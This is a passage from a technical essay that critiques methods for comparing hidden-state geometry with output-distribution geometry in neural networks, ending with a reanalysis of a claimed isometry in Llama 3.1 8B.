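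Many ecologists tried to correct for this with a partial Mantel test, which first removes whatever a straight-line fit to a third matrix, usually of geographical distances, can predict. Guillot and Rousset found that the correction barely helped, because a straight line captures little of the smooth variation. They also ran the test on the measured elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and a simulated infection rate as smooth as that of a real parasite there. The simulated rate was unrelated to elevation, but the test reported a link in 27.5 per cent of simulations.

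Weekdays, months, letters and ages all have an order that causes this problem, because hidden states and outputs both change gradually along it. A small Mantel p-value would show that the two distance matrices don't both follow this order by chance, which few people would doubt, but not that they match in any other way.

Guillot and Rousset say the test is valid if at least one of the quantities has no such smoothness and each behaves statistically the same way everywhere. For values on a regular grid, they suggest shifting all the labels together, which preserves their order. But if the days of the week form an evenly spaced loop, a shift leaves every distance unchanged and so tests nothing. Only the irregular part of such a match is informative. For example, the order of the week alone would not explain why Saturday and Sunday were closer together than other neighbouring days in both matrices.

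### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a distance matrix back into points. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set out the classical version. It relies on the identity

$$d_{ij}^2=\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j.$$

If we knew the inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$, we could find the points. The two squared lengths are in the way, but the first is the same all along row $i$ and the second all the way down column $j$. We can remove both by double-centring: subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. Multiplying by $-\tfrac12$ leaves the inner products between the points, measured from their centre. In matrix form,

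$$S=-\tfrac12\,H D_2 H,\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $D_2$ holds the squared distances.

In the toy model, the squared distances from spring's hidden state to the four seasons are 0, 2, 4 and 2. Every row and column averages 2, so double-centring gives −2, 0, 2 and 0, and multiplying by $-\tfrac12$ gives 1, 0, −1 and 0. These are the inner products of spring's hidden state, $(1,0)$, with the four hidden states.

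The last step finds the eigenvectors of $S$, the lists of numbers that $S$ only stretches or shrinks. Each eigenvector has one entry per answer, and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue (the stretching factor) gives each answer one coordinate. The eigenvalue is the total squared spread along that coordinate, so for a two-dimensional map we keep the coordinates with the two largest eigenvalues.

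| Distances in the toy model | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Straight line between hidden states | 2, 2, 0 |
| Hellinger between outputs, $k=2$ | 0.290, 0.290, 0.062 |
| Hellinger between outputs, $k=10$ | 0.500, 0.500, 0.487 |
| Along the circle of hidden states | 4.93, 4.93, −2.47 |

A fourth eigenvalue is always zero because of the centring. The hidden states lie in a plane, so their third eigenvalue is zero too. At $k=2$ the outputs extend slightly into a third dimension, with spring and autumn just above the plane of the loop and summer and winter just below it. At $k=10$ the outputs spread about equally in all three dimensions, so the four are almost equally far from one another and form a nearly regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four equal triangular faces.

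The MDS eigenvalues therefore show a change that leaves $r$ at 1. The third eigenvalue's share of the total rises from 0.096 at $k=2$ to 0.327 at $k=10$, and these shares equal the Procrustes errors in the earlier table. A two-dimensional MDS map would not show the change, because the first two coordinates form a perfect square at both values of $k$. The two maps would look like identical loops, so the eigenvalues need to be reported with them.

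The RV coefficient, which is the correlation between the double-centred tables, also shows the change, falling from 0.989 at $k=2$ to 0.824 at $k=10$ for the toy model. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) identifies double-centring as the main difference between such coefficients and Mantel's, and cites simulations in which a test based on a generalised RV coefficient detected real associations more often than the Mantel test.

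The negative eigenvalue in the last row means that no arrangement of points has those straight-line distances, since a coordinate can't be the square root of a negative number. Along the circle, the routes from spring to autumn through summer and through winter are equally long, and both are shortest paths. If these were straight-line distances, summer and winter would both have to lie halfway between spring and autumn, which would put them in the same place even though they are 3.14 apart. A flat map that leaves out the negative eigenvalue keeps opposite seasons 3.14 apart but draws neighbours 2.22 apart instead of 1.57. An MDS map of along-curve distances is therefore distorted even when it shows a clean loop.

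### Why a plain ordering bends into an arch

MDS often places ordered items, such as ages and letters, along an arch known as a horseshoe rather than a straight line. For example, if the outputs for ages 20, 40 and 60 have Hellinger distances of 0.9 between neighbours and 1 between the two ends, MDS puts the three points in a triangle, because on a straight line the ends would have to be 1.8 apart.

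Diaconis and colleagues found the effect in votes of the United States House of Representatives. Using 669 votes from 2005, they defined the distance $d$ between any two of 401 members as the share of votes on which the two disagreed. Large distances seemed less meaningful than small ones, so they replaced $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which levels off as $d$ grows. In three dimensions, MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

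To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues analysed members evenly spaced along a single line from left to right, at positions $x$ between 0 and 1. With exact distances, MDS would recover the line. With the levelled-off ones, the first two coordinates are approximately proportional to

$$\sin\bigl(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\bigl(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\bigr),$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The first mostly rises from one end of the line to the other, while the second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, although the only thing that varies is the position on the line.

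Outputs measured by Hellinger distance are open to the same effect. In terms of the Bhattacharyya distance $D_B$, the squared Hellinger distance is

$$H^2=1-e^{-D_B}.$$

Diaconis and colleagues used this formula in place of the squared distances in their analysis. If the Bhattacharyya distance between two ages were proportional to the number of years between them, MDS on the Hellinger distances would produce their horseshoe.

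The arch is real in this case, because the square roots of the probabilities do follow a curved path on their sphere. But the bend comes from the way the distance levels off, and it would appear for any ordered set of answers with sharply peaked outputs. Finding an arch in both the hidden states and the outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model arranges ages the same way in both. The order and spacing of the points along each arch are more informative than its shape.

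### A high score from a single pixel

Two systems can score high on representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares their distance matrices, without working in similar ways. Neuroscientists have often taken a high score as evidence that they do, but *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which that inference is certainly wrong.

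In one experiment, an image-recognition network was trained on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others were trained on copies with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These other networks classified the altered images perfectly but did little better than guessing when the pixel was missing, so they had learned to use the pixel and ignore the object. In one version, the pixel positions were close together for categories that produced similar hidden activity in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances.

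Dujmović and colleagues also tested this with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They trained a network to rely on a small patch whose positions mirrored the distances in those recordings. This network matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did. For human data, they matched the score of an ordinary network without copying the brain's distances. They positioned the patch using a simple hierarchy, with animate categories near one another and inanimate ones further away.

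They claim only that hidden cues of this kind could explain published results. They still consider RSA useful when one of the matrices comes from an explicit hypothesis, such as one about the brightness of the images. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues recommend altering the images to remove the cues and testing again.

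For weekdays, the calendar could have the same role as the hierarchy. Any quantity inside the model that follows the order of the week could match the outputs without affecting them, like the inert copy in the four-season model. A matrix of calendar distances would be the obvious hypothesis to compare with both the internal and the output distances.

A low score can also mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to compute known features of their inputs. Two networks that computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network computing only simpler, linear features. The analysis used Euclidean distance, which gives most weight to the features that vary most, and these may not be the ones that matter for the comparison.

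Networks that compute the same function can have different distance matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves this for networks whose layers only multiply and add. If the function is the only constraint on such a network, its internal similarities can drift while its outputs stay fixed, and its RSA scores fluctuate unpredictably. The scores reliably reflect what the networks compute only if further constraints force a unique similarity matrix.

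## Does a model's output fix the geometry of its hidden states?

A model's outputs do not determine the distances among its hidden states, even though the hidden state determines the output. At the last layer, this relationship is simple enough to write exactly.

### At the last layer

The softmax formula divides by a total. If we call the logarithm of that total $A$, the log probability of each token is its score minus $A$:

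$$A(h)=\ln\sum_b e^{\,w_b\cdot h},\qquad \ln p_a=w_a\cdot h-A(h).$$

Putting this into the KL divergence between the outputs of two final hidden states $h$ and $h'$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=A(h')-A(h)-\bar w\cdot(h'-h),$$

where $\bar w$, the weighted average of the unembedding vectors from the earlier formula, is also the slope of $A$ at $h$. The right-hand side is therefore the height of $A$ at $h'$ above the flat plane that touches it at $h$. For a bowl-shaped function such as $A$, mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, and Park and colleagues base their account of hidden-state geometry on it.

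In the toy model, the total is 9.524 for every season, so $A$ is 2.254 at all four hidden states. At spring the slope is $(1.523,0)$, so the touching plane drops by 1.523 for every unit we move left. It is 1.523 lower at summer and 3.046 lower at autumn. These drops are the KL divergences from the earlier table.

If $A$ were half the squared length of $h$, the KL divergence would be half the squared straight-line distance, and the two geometries would match everywhere. But $A$ is curved near the centre and almost straight further out. Moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the slope by 1.523, moving on to $(2,0)$ changes it by only 0.405, and the slope never exceeds 2 however far $h$ moves in that direction.

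Park and colleagues treat the slope as a second set of coordinates for the same output, which they call dual coordinates. They use them for steering with a probe, a linear score of how strongly a hidden state expresses a concept. They prove that moving in a straight line in the dual coordinates reaches a given score with the smallest KL divergence from the original output. That path is generally curved in hidden-state space.

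### Small changes at earlier layers

For a small change $d$ in the final hidden state, we can approximate $A$ by a quadratic function. The terms proportional to $d$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H\,d,\qquad H=\sum_a p_a(w_a-\bar w)(w_a-\bar w)^{\top}.$$

The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how widely the unembedding vectors spread around their average, with each vector weighted by its token's current probability. A change in the hidden state has a large effect on the output distribution if it raises the scores of some likely tokens relative to others, and no effect if it raises every token's score equally.

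At spring, $H$ is 0.840 times the identity matrix, so a step of 0.1 in any direction should produce a KL divergence of 0.0042, which matches the exact value for the step from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.1)$. The factor is 2 at the centre, where all four seasons are equally likely, and 0.141 at $(2,0)$, where the model is nearly certain of spring. The same small step therefore produces about 14 times as much KL divergence at the centre as at $(2,0)$.

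Most isometry tests use an earlier layer. The remaining layers turn an earlier hidden state into a final one, and for small changes this mapping is approximately linear. Its Jacobian $J$ is the table that lists how much each entry of the final state changes per unit of change in each entry of the earlier state. A small change $d$ at the earlier layer becomes $Jd$ at the last, and substituting this gives

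$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,(Jd)^{\top}H\,(Jd)=\tfrac12\,d^{\top}G\,d,\qquad G=J^{\top}HJ.$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback Fisher metric. Suppose the toy model has an earlier layer in which the first entry is ten times as large, so that spring is $(10,0)$, and the next layer divides that entry by ten. At spring in the earlier layer, $G$ has 0.0084 and 0.840 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a step of 1 in the first entry changes the output as much as a step of 0.1 in the second.

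Picozzi checked the formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He made the changes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. For each change, he first computed $G$ and predicted the KL divergence with no adjustable constant, then measured the actual divergence. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

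Calculus guarantees this agreement for small enough steps, so the check mainly confirms that his steps were small enough and his $G$ was correct. The guarantee doesn't extend to the distances between centroids, which can be much larger. For the whole step from spring to summer in the toy model, the formula gives 0.840, while the true KL divergence is 1.523.

We can extend $G$ to long distances by adding up $\sqrt{d^{\top}Gd}$ over tiny steps $d$ along a curve, but the total is the Fisher–Rao length of the path that the output follows, so the hidden-state and output geometries match by construction.

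### Different hidden states, same outputs

The stretched layer in the last example also shows why outputs can't determine straight-line distances. The modified model feeds the same final states into the same softmax, so its outputs are identical to the original model's, even though the distances inside the stretched layer are very different.

| Pair | Original hidden states | First entry ten times as large | Hellinger distance between outputs |
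|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring seasons | 1.414 | 10.05 | 0.593 |
| Spring and autumn | 2 | 20 | 0.762 |
| Summer and winter | 2 | 2 | 0.762 |

The Pearson correlation between hidden-state distances and output distances falls from 1 to 0.09, and the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0. Summer and winter now have the closest hidden states of any pair, even though no pair has outputs that are further apart.

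This particular stretch preserves the relative along-curve distances between the seasons. The circle becomes an ellipse with the seasons at the ends of its two axes, and the four quarters of an ellipse are equally long. If seven weekdays were spaced evenly around the circle, the stretch would lengthen some of the gaps between them much more than others.

Any invertible linear change of the hidden coordinates works the same way, provided that the next layer undoes it. Picozzi calls this an exact freedom in the activation geometry. Many models narrow this freedom somewhat because they rescale their hidden states. The rescaling would shrink the stretched state for "spring" ten times as much as the state for "summer", so a linear correction afterwards could not restore the original states exactly. This limit on the hidden distances comes from the network's design, not from its outputs.

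Output distributions don't have this freedom. According to Chentsov's theorem, Fisher–Rao distance is, up to overall scale, the only local measure of distance between distributions that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information. For example, splitting "Spring" into two spellings that always occur in the same proportion adds an outcome but no information, so it should not change the distance between any two distributions. Picozzi concludes that outputs, unlike hidden states, have a natural geometry.

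He then compared ten independently trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers as well as state-space and recurrent models, which process text by updating a running state. On natural text, the rank correlation between two models' output distances averaged 0.88. For activation distances, it averaged 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last.

These comparisons are between models, so they don't directly measure how well hidden states match outputs within any one model. But if outputs fixed hidden-state distances, models with outputs this similar should have about equally similar hidden-state distances. Still, the hidden-state agreement of 0.62 is far above zero. When Picozzi applied random stretches that left all the outputs unchanged, the agreement between activations steadily fell. Separate training runs therefore seem to arrive at partly similar hidden-state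 distances that their outputs did not require.

### How far the metric is from Euclidean

A real model's hidden-state distances could still track its outputs if $G$ happened to be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is at spring in the original toy model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measured how close it is. They looked for the constant $c$ that brings $cI$ nearest to $G$ and reported the error that remains as a share of the size of $G$. In $n$ dimensions that share is

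$$\min_c\frac{\lVert G-cI\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}=\sqrt{1-\frac{(\operatorname{tr}G)^2}{n\,\lVert G\rVert^2}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}G$ is the sum of the diagonal and $\lVert G\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It is 0 for the original toy model at spring and 0.70 for the stretched one.

In GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose hidden states have 768 entries, they could compute $G$ in full, and did so for 100 pieces of text at each of four layers. The middle column below gives an estimate, based on the entropy of the eigenvalues of $G$, of how many directions account for most of the effect on the output.

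| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Effective number of directions, out of 768 | Error of the best multiple of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 29 | 99.4% |
| 9 | 117 | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131 | 98.0% |

For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are larger and have 4,096 entries per hidden state, Wang and colleagues could only approximate the 50 strongest directions. The effective number of directions among those 50 was between three and six at every layer they tried.

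Most directions in these hidden spaces therefore hardly affect the next token. That makes straight-line distance risky for arbitrary hidden states, but it could still work for centroids. A metric that weighted 34 directions equally and ignored the other 734 would also have an error of 97.8 per cent. Seven weekday centroids vary in at most six directions, and $G$ could weight those six almost equally. Wang and colleagues measured $G$ on ordinary sentences chosen to study verb forms, so their results don't rule this out.

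They also tested how ignoring $G$ affects steering. They steered models from one verb form to another, such as from "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. Replacing $G$ with the identity increased this change by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B, and 2.45 in those of Qwen3-8B.

Three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Picozzi likewise found the largest benefit in early to middle layers and a smaller one towards the output. Wurgaft and colleagues ran their isometry test at layer 28 of 32 in a close relative of Llama-3-8B. Straight-line distance is probably less misleading at that depth than halfway through the model.

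### Information for later tokens

Stretching a hidden state rearranges information that the output already reflects. Hidden states can also contain information that has no effect on the next token, because a transformer reuses the states at earlier positions when it predicts later tokens.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this question using artificial languages simple enough to analyse completely. A machine with a few internal states generates each language, emitting a token each time it moves between states. One example repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the sequence has to work out where in the cycle the machine is.

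The reader's belief state is the probability of each machine state, given the tokens so far. If the row vector $\eta$ holds these probabilities and the reader then sees token $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where entry $i,j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

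| Tokens so far | Probability that the machine is about to emit 0, 1 or a random digit | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three rows have the same next-token distribution, so every output distance between them is zero. But a model that gave all three the same internal representation, and kept no other record of the difference, would be bad at predicting the token after the next one.

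Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such languages and looked for the belief states inside them. In their first experiment, the machine had three states and three tokens, and the belief states formed a fractal in a triangle. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 entries of the model's final hidden state. The predictions closely followed the fractal. This pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the middle of the triangle.

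The next language, Random–Random–XOR, comes from a machine that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The machine has 36 possible belief states, many of which imply the same next-token distribution. No single layer's hidden state, including the final one, contained the belief-state pattern. Shai and colleagues recovered it only after joining the hidden states of all the layers into one vector.

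They then took the average position of each belief state in this recovered pattern and computed the distance between every pair, much as an isometry test does with centroids. These distances closely fitted the distances between the true belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95), but fitted the distances between next-token distributions poorly ($R^2$ of 0.31). Both fits were good in the three-token language, where different belief states generally lead to different next-token predictions.

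The comparison somewhat favours the belief states, because Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to reproduce them and did not do the same for the next-token distributions. The distances are also not raw straight-line distances between hidden states. Even so, the recovered pattern separates belief states with identical next-token distributions, so the transformer must have stored information that is not in its next-token output.

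These models were tiny, with machines of three to five states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. In natural language, the number of possible belief states would far exceed the size of a hidden state, so a model could only store them in compressed form. Good prediction also doesn't require a network's hidden states to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the Random–Random–XOR language perfectly without doing so.

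In an isometry test, averaging over prompts removes information that varies among prompts with the same answer but keeps information tied to the answer. For example, if a model represented Saturday and Sunday as weekend days for use later in the sentence, their centroids could be close together even if their next-token distributions were not. Such information can fade before the last layer, as it did for Random–Random–XOR, which is another reason to expect a better match late in the model.

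### Why training might produce a match

A model's outputs don't determine the distances between its hidden states, so any match between those straight-line distances and the distances between outputs is an empirical result of training. Both geometries may get their structure from the training text, as Goodfire suggested for weekdays.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked this out for word embeddings, which are simpler models that learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ appear together, these models learn vectors whose inner products approximate

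$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This co-occurrence measure is positive for words that appear together more often than expected by chance and negative for words that do so less often. Karkada and colleagues found that its value for a pair of calendar months depends mostly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December.

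Suppose that $M$ is 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposites. These values are the inner products of the vectors, so neighbours are $\sqrt{2-1}=1$ apart and opposites are $\sqrt{2-0.5}=1.22$ apart. After centring, we can place spring at $(0.612,0,0.25)$, summer at $(0,0.612,-0.25)$, autumn at $(-0.612,0,0.25)$ and winter at $(0,-0.612,-0.25)$. The first two coordinates put the seasons on a circle, and the third alternates in sign, so the loop bends up and down like a saddle. The only input was how often the words co-occur at each interval, which was enough to produce the loop.

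The same thing happens for any number of evenly spaced items around a loop. The vectors consist of waves with one cycle per loop, two cycles per loop, and so on. If $M$ falls off exponentially with the interval, as Karkada and colleagues found for months, waves with fewer cycles are larger, so the two largest components show a circle. But by their formula, the two-cycle wave is always at least half as large as the one-cycle wave, so the curve bends considerably outside the circle's plane.

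Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the month vectors still formed a circle in calendar order. Co-occurrences between the months and other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. This took only a few strongly seasonal words, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. They explain this with a model in which the time of year influences how often many words appear. As the number of seasonal words grows, the periodic patterns they share become so strong that changing the 144 co-occurrence entries for pairs of months hardly affects them.

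Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other kinds of symmetry. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens, the interval between two months alone accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their co-occurrence. The positions they predicted for the months matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. They also used the symmetries of chord sequences in Bach's chorales to predict the arrangement of the vectors for 24 chords, with an average cosine of 0.98.

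The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models, but those models adjust their hidden states to the context. For example, when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Co-occurrence may also explain only part of the geometry. Picozzi compared the final hidden states of two language models with those of a vision model trained without any text, and found a rank correlation of 0.39 between their distances. Controlling for how often the words co-occur left 84 per cent of the association.

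If the outputs for weekday questions have the same symmetry, they must form a loop of the same kind. Any distances that depend only on the number of steps around a loop produce the same set of waves under multidimensional scaling. This would explain why the days have the same order in both spaces. It doesn't explain proportional distances, because symmetry doesn't determine the size of each wave. At $k=10$ the toy model's hidden states and outputs are both perfectly symmetric, but the outputs have a large extra wave that the hidden states lack.

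Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a reason why along-curve distances might be proportional. They start from distances between concepts, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each concept value has its own direction in hidden space, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared concept distance $d^2$. For vectors of length 1,

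$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos\theta=2g(0)-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

The length of every small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding concept distance, and so is the total length. This holds however similarity behaves for distant values, but it requires the same $g$ to apply everywhere along the curve, which is a local version of the symmetry in Karkada and colleagues' account.

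The same argument applies to outputs, where the overlap between two distributions is the cosine similarity of their square-root vectors. If this overlap falls in the same way everywhere along the curve, along-curve distances between outputs are also proportional to concept distances. Hidden-state and output distances would then be proportional to each other, giving a scaled isometry without any direct link between the two geometries.

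Modell and colleagues tested only the geometry of the hidden states, by correlating distances along the curve with distances between concepts. The correlation was 0.97 for dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and the evidence for colours was weaker. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances were not proportional to the number of years because more recent years were further apart.

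After seeing this, they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation of distances rose to 0.99. Because they chose this scale to fit the data, the high correlation is weaker evidence than the correlation for dates. If the scale is right, distances between outputs about years could be proportional to distances between hidden states only if the outputs also differed more between 1990 and 1999 than between 1900 and 1909.

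## What did the isometry test on Llama 3.1 8B show?

Wurgaft and colleagues measured distances along fitted curves in hidden-state space and output-distribution space. They found correlations between 0.89 and 0.999, which they interpret as an approximate isometry. However, distances along two curves that pass through the same answers in the same order are usually highly correlated, even if the hidden states and outputs have nothing else in common. For weekdays, months, letters and ages, random hidden states could give correlations about as high as the real ones.

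### Six tasks and their scores

Four of the tasks are the arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The weekday task pairs each day with an interval of one to seven days, and the month task pairs each month with one to seven months. In the letter task, the model has to count on one or two letters from a given letter, and the prompt stops just before the answer. In the age task, the prompt gives Alice's age and how many years older Bob is, from one to ten, and the model has to give Bob's age. The answers run from C to Z for letters and from 10 to 100 for ages.

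Each task uses a single wording, so the prompts for one answer differ only in the starting point and the interval. A weekday or month centroid averages seven prompts, and nearly every age centroid averages ten. A letter centroid averages only two, such as "one after C" and "two after B" for D.

The other two tasks use arrangements that the model could not have learned in training. In one, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 sites of a five-by-five grid. They then moved at random between neighbouring sites, never turning straight back, and recorded the noun at each site. After 2,048 nouns, the model has to predict the next one, which must belong to a neighbour of the current site. The last task uses a nine-by-nine grid wrapped into a cylinder. In that task, the model put more than 80 per cent of its probability on permitted neighbours.

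For all six tasks, they used the last token's hidden state at layer 28. On the grid and the cylinder, they averaged the results for each site and fitted a thin-plate spline, the smoothest surface that passes through every centroid, instead of a curve. To measure the distance between two sites, they drew a straight segment between their grid coordinates, mapped it onto the surface and added up the lengths of many small steps along it.

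The isometry score is the Pearson correlation between these distances in hidden space and in output space. The comparison score is the correlation between straight-line distances between hidden states and the same output distances.

| Task | Answers or sites | Along the curve or surface in both spaces | Straight line for hidden states, along the curve or surface for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
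| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cylinder | 81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the distance between two points on the hidden-state curve matches the distance between the output distributions those points produce. Goodfire calls this "a precise correspondence". The evidence for calling it an "isometry" is in the table.

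### Two curves through the same answers

Wurgaft and colleagues do not report the following calculations, most of which need only the definition of along-curve distance. Suppose five answers lie in order along a curve in each space. The four steps between them have lengths 1, 2, 1 and 2 in hidden space, and 2, 1, 2 and 1 in output space. Neighbours that are close together in hidden space are therefore far apart in output space, and vice versa, so the correlation between the step lengths is −1.

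The isometry score, though, uses all ten pairs of answers, and measures the distance between two answers by adding up the steps between them. The first and third answers are 3 apart in both spaces, the first and fourth are 4 apart in one and 5 in the other, and the first and last are 6 apart in both. Over the ten pairs, the correlation between the two sets of distances is $r=0.875$.

The agreement comes from the number of steps, which is the same in both spaces. Over several steps, the long and short ones average out, so the number of steps determines most of the distance. This effect becomes stronger as the number of answers grows. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by their mean, and suppose that the steps in one space are independent of those in the other but equally variable. For $N$ answers along an open curve, with $N$ large,

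$$r\approx1-\frac{2.4\,c^2}{N}.$$

With $c=0.5$, the steps vary a great deal, yet $r$ is about 0.975 for 24 letters and 0.993 for 91 ages.

Distances around a loop vary less, because no two answers can be more than half the loop apart. The same calculation gives roughly $1-8c^2/N$. For twelve months with $c=0.4$, this is about 0.89, the score in the table, so the month result is about what we would expect if the two loops had the same order but unrelated spacing. The formula is only rough for seven weekdays, but loops with unrelated spacing would need much more even steps, with $c$ around 0.1, to reach 0.99.

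The correlation can be high even if the points are joined in the wrong order. In the toy model, suppose we join the seasons in the order spring, autumn, summer, winter and back to spring in both spaces. The straight steps between hidden states alternate between 2 and 1.414, and the Hellinger steps between outputs alternate between 0.762 and 0.593. If we measure each pair's distance the shorter way round this loop, $r$ is 0.997. The correct order gives 1, so the test barely distinguishes the two orders.

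### Random hidden states would score as high

Very even steps are easy to get in a space with many dimensions. If we replace every hidden-state centroid with 64 random numbers, each squared distance between two points is a sum of 64 random terms. Such sums vary little relative to their size, so all the points are about equally far apart, and $c$ is only about 0.09.

Suppose also that the model is completely confident and always puts all its probability on the right answer. The Hellinger distance between any two outputs is then 1, whether the answers are neighbours or at opposite ends of the sequence. Under these assumptions, neither space has any geometry that could match the other's.

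If we join the answers in order anyway, with straight segments in hidden space and great-circle arcs in output space, the distances along the two curves correlate almost perfectly. On average, $r$ would be about 0.99 for seven weekdays or twelve months and above 0.999 for 24 letters or 91 ages. Random hidden states would give a higher $r$ than the real ones for months and about the same $r$ for the other three tasks. The actual test uses smooth curves, which would change these figures slightly, but the reason for them would be the same.

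Random errors in the centroids can raise the score for the same reason. Noise normally lowers a correlation, but here it lengthens every step by a similar amount, which makes the steps more even. This would affect the letter centroids most, since each averages only two prompts.

In Llama's hidden states, the weekday and month centroids form loops in calendar order in their first two principal components, even before any curve is fitted. But the along-curve score would be high with or without such a loop.

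The score of 0.999 for letters and ages does rule out a large, steady drift in step size that occurs in one space but not the other. Suppose the steps are equal in output space but grow steadily in hidden space until the last is three times as long as the first. Then $r$ falls to about 0.976 however many answers there are, because the drift does not average out over many steps. At 0.999, a steady drift can change the step size by only about a fifth from one end to the other. Real models can have such drifts, like the widening gaps between years that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. If Llama's hidden states for ages have a similar drift, its outputs must have nearly the same one.

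The MDS maps of letters and ages provide no evidence beyond the score. Along an open curve, the distance from C to E is the distance from C to D plus the distance from D to E, so MDS can reproduce the distances perfectly by placing the answers on a straight line. The maps of the two spaces were therefore certain to look similar, and would have been even with random hidden states.

Deep Manifold's *Single Token Geometry 04*, a critical blog post, raises a different objection, that Wurgaft and colleagues fit both curves to recorded data and give no mathematical reason why the two should match. It still treats the isometry as valuable evidence and suggests that hidden states and outputs match because both come from the same constrained computation. That explanation is too weak, because the stretched toy model has the same kind of link, yet its straight-line distances don't match. The shared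 order already explains most of the correlation in along-curve distances.

### Points between the answers

For four of the six tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues added points along the path between every pair of centroids so they could compare the geometry there as well. They added four points per pair for weekdays and one per pair for months, letters and the grid. The ages and the cylinder sites were already dense enough.

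For weekdays, this adds 84 points to the seven centroids, giving 91 points and 4,095 pairwise distances. But the added points contain no new measurements, because the seven centroids and the choice of curve determine their positions.

Wurgaft and colleagues left out every pair of points on the path between the same two centroids, because these pairs would raise the correlation artificially. For example, a point halfway from Monday to Thursday has a distance to Thursday that is part of the Monday-to-Thursday distance, which is already in the comparison. This exclusion removes 315 of the 4,095 weekday pairs.

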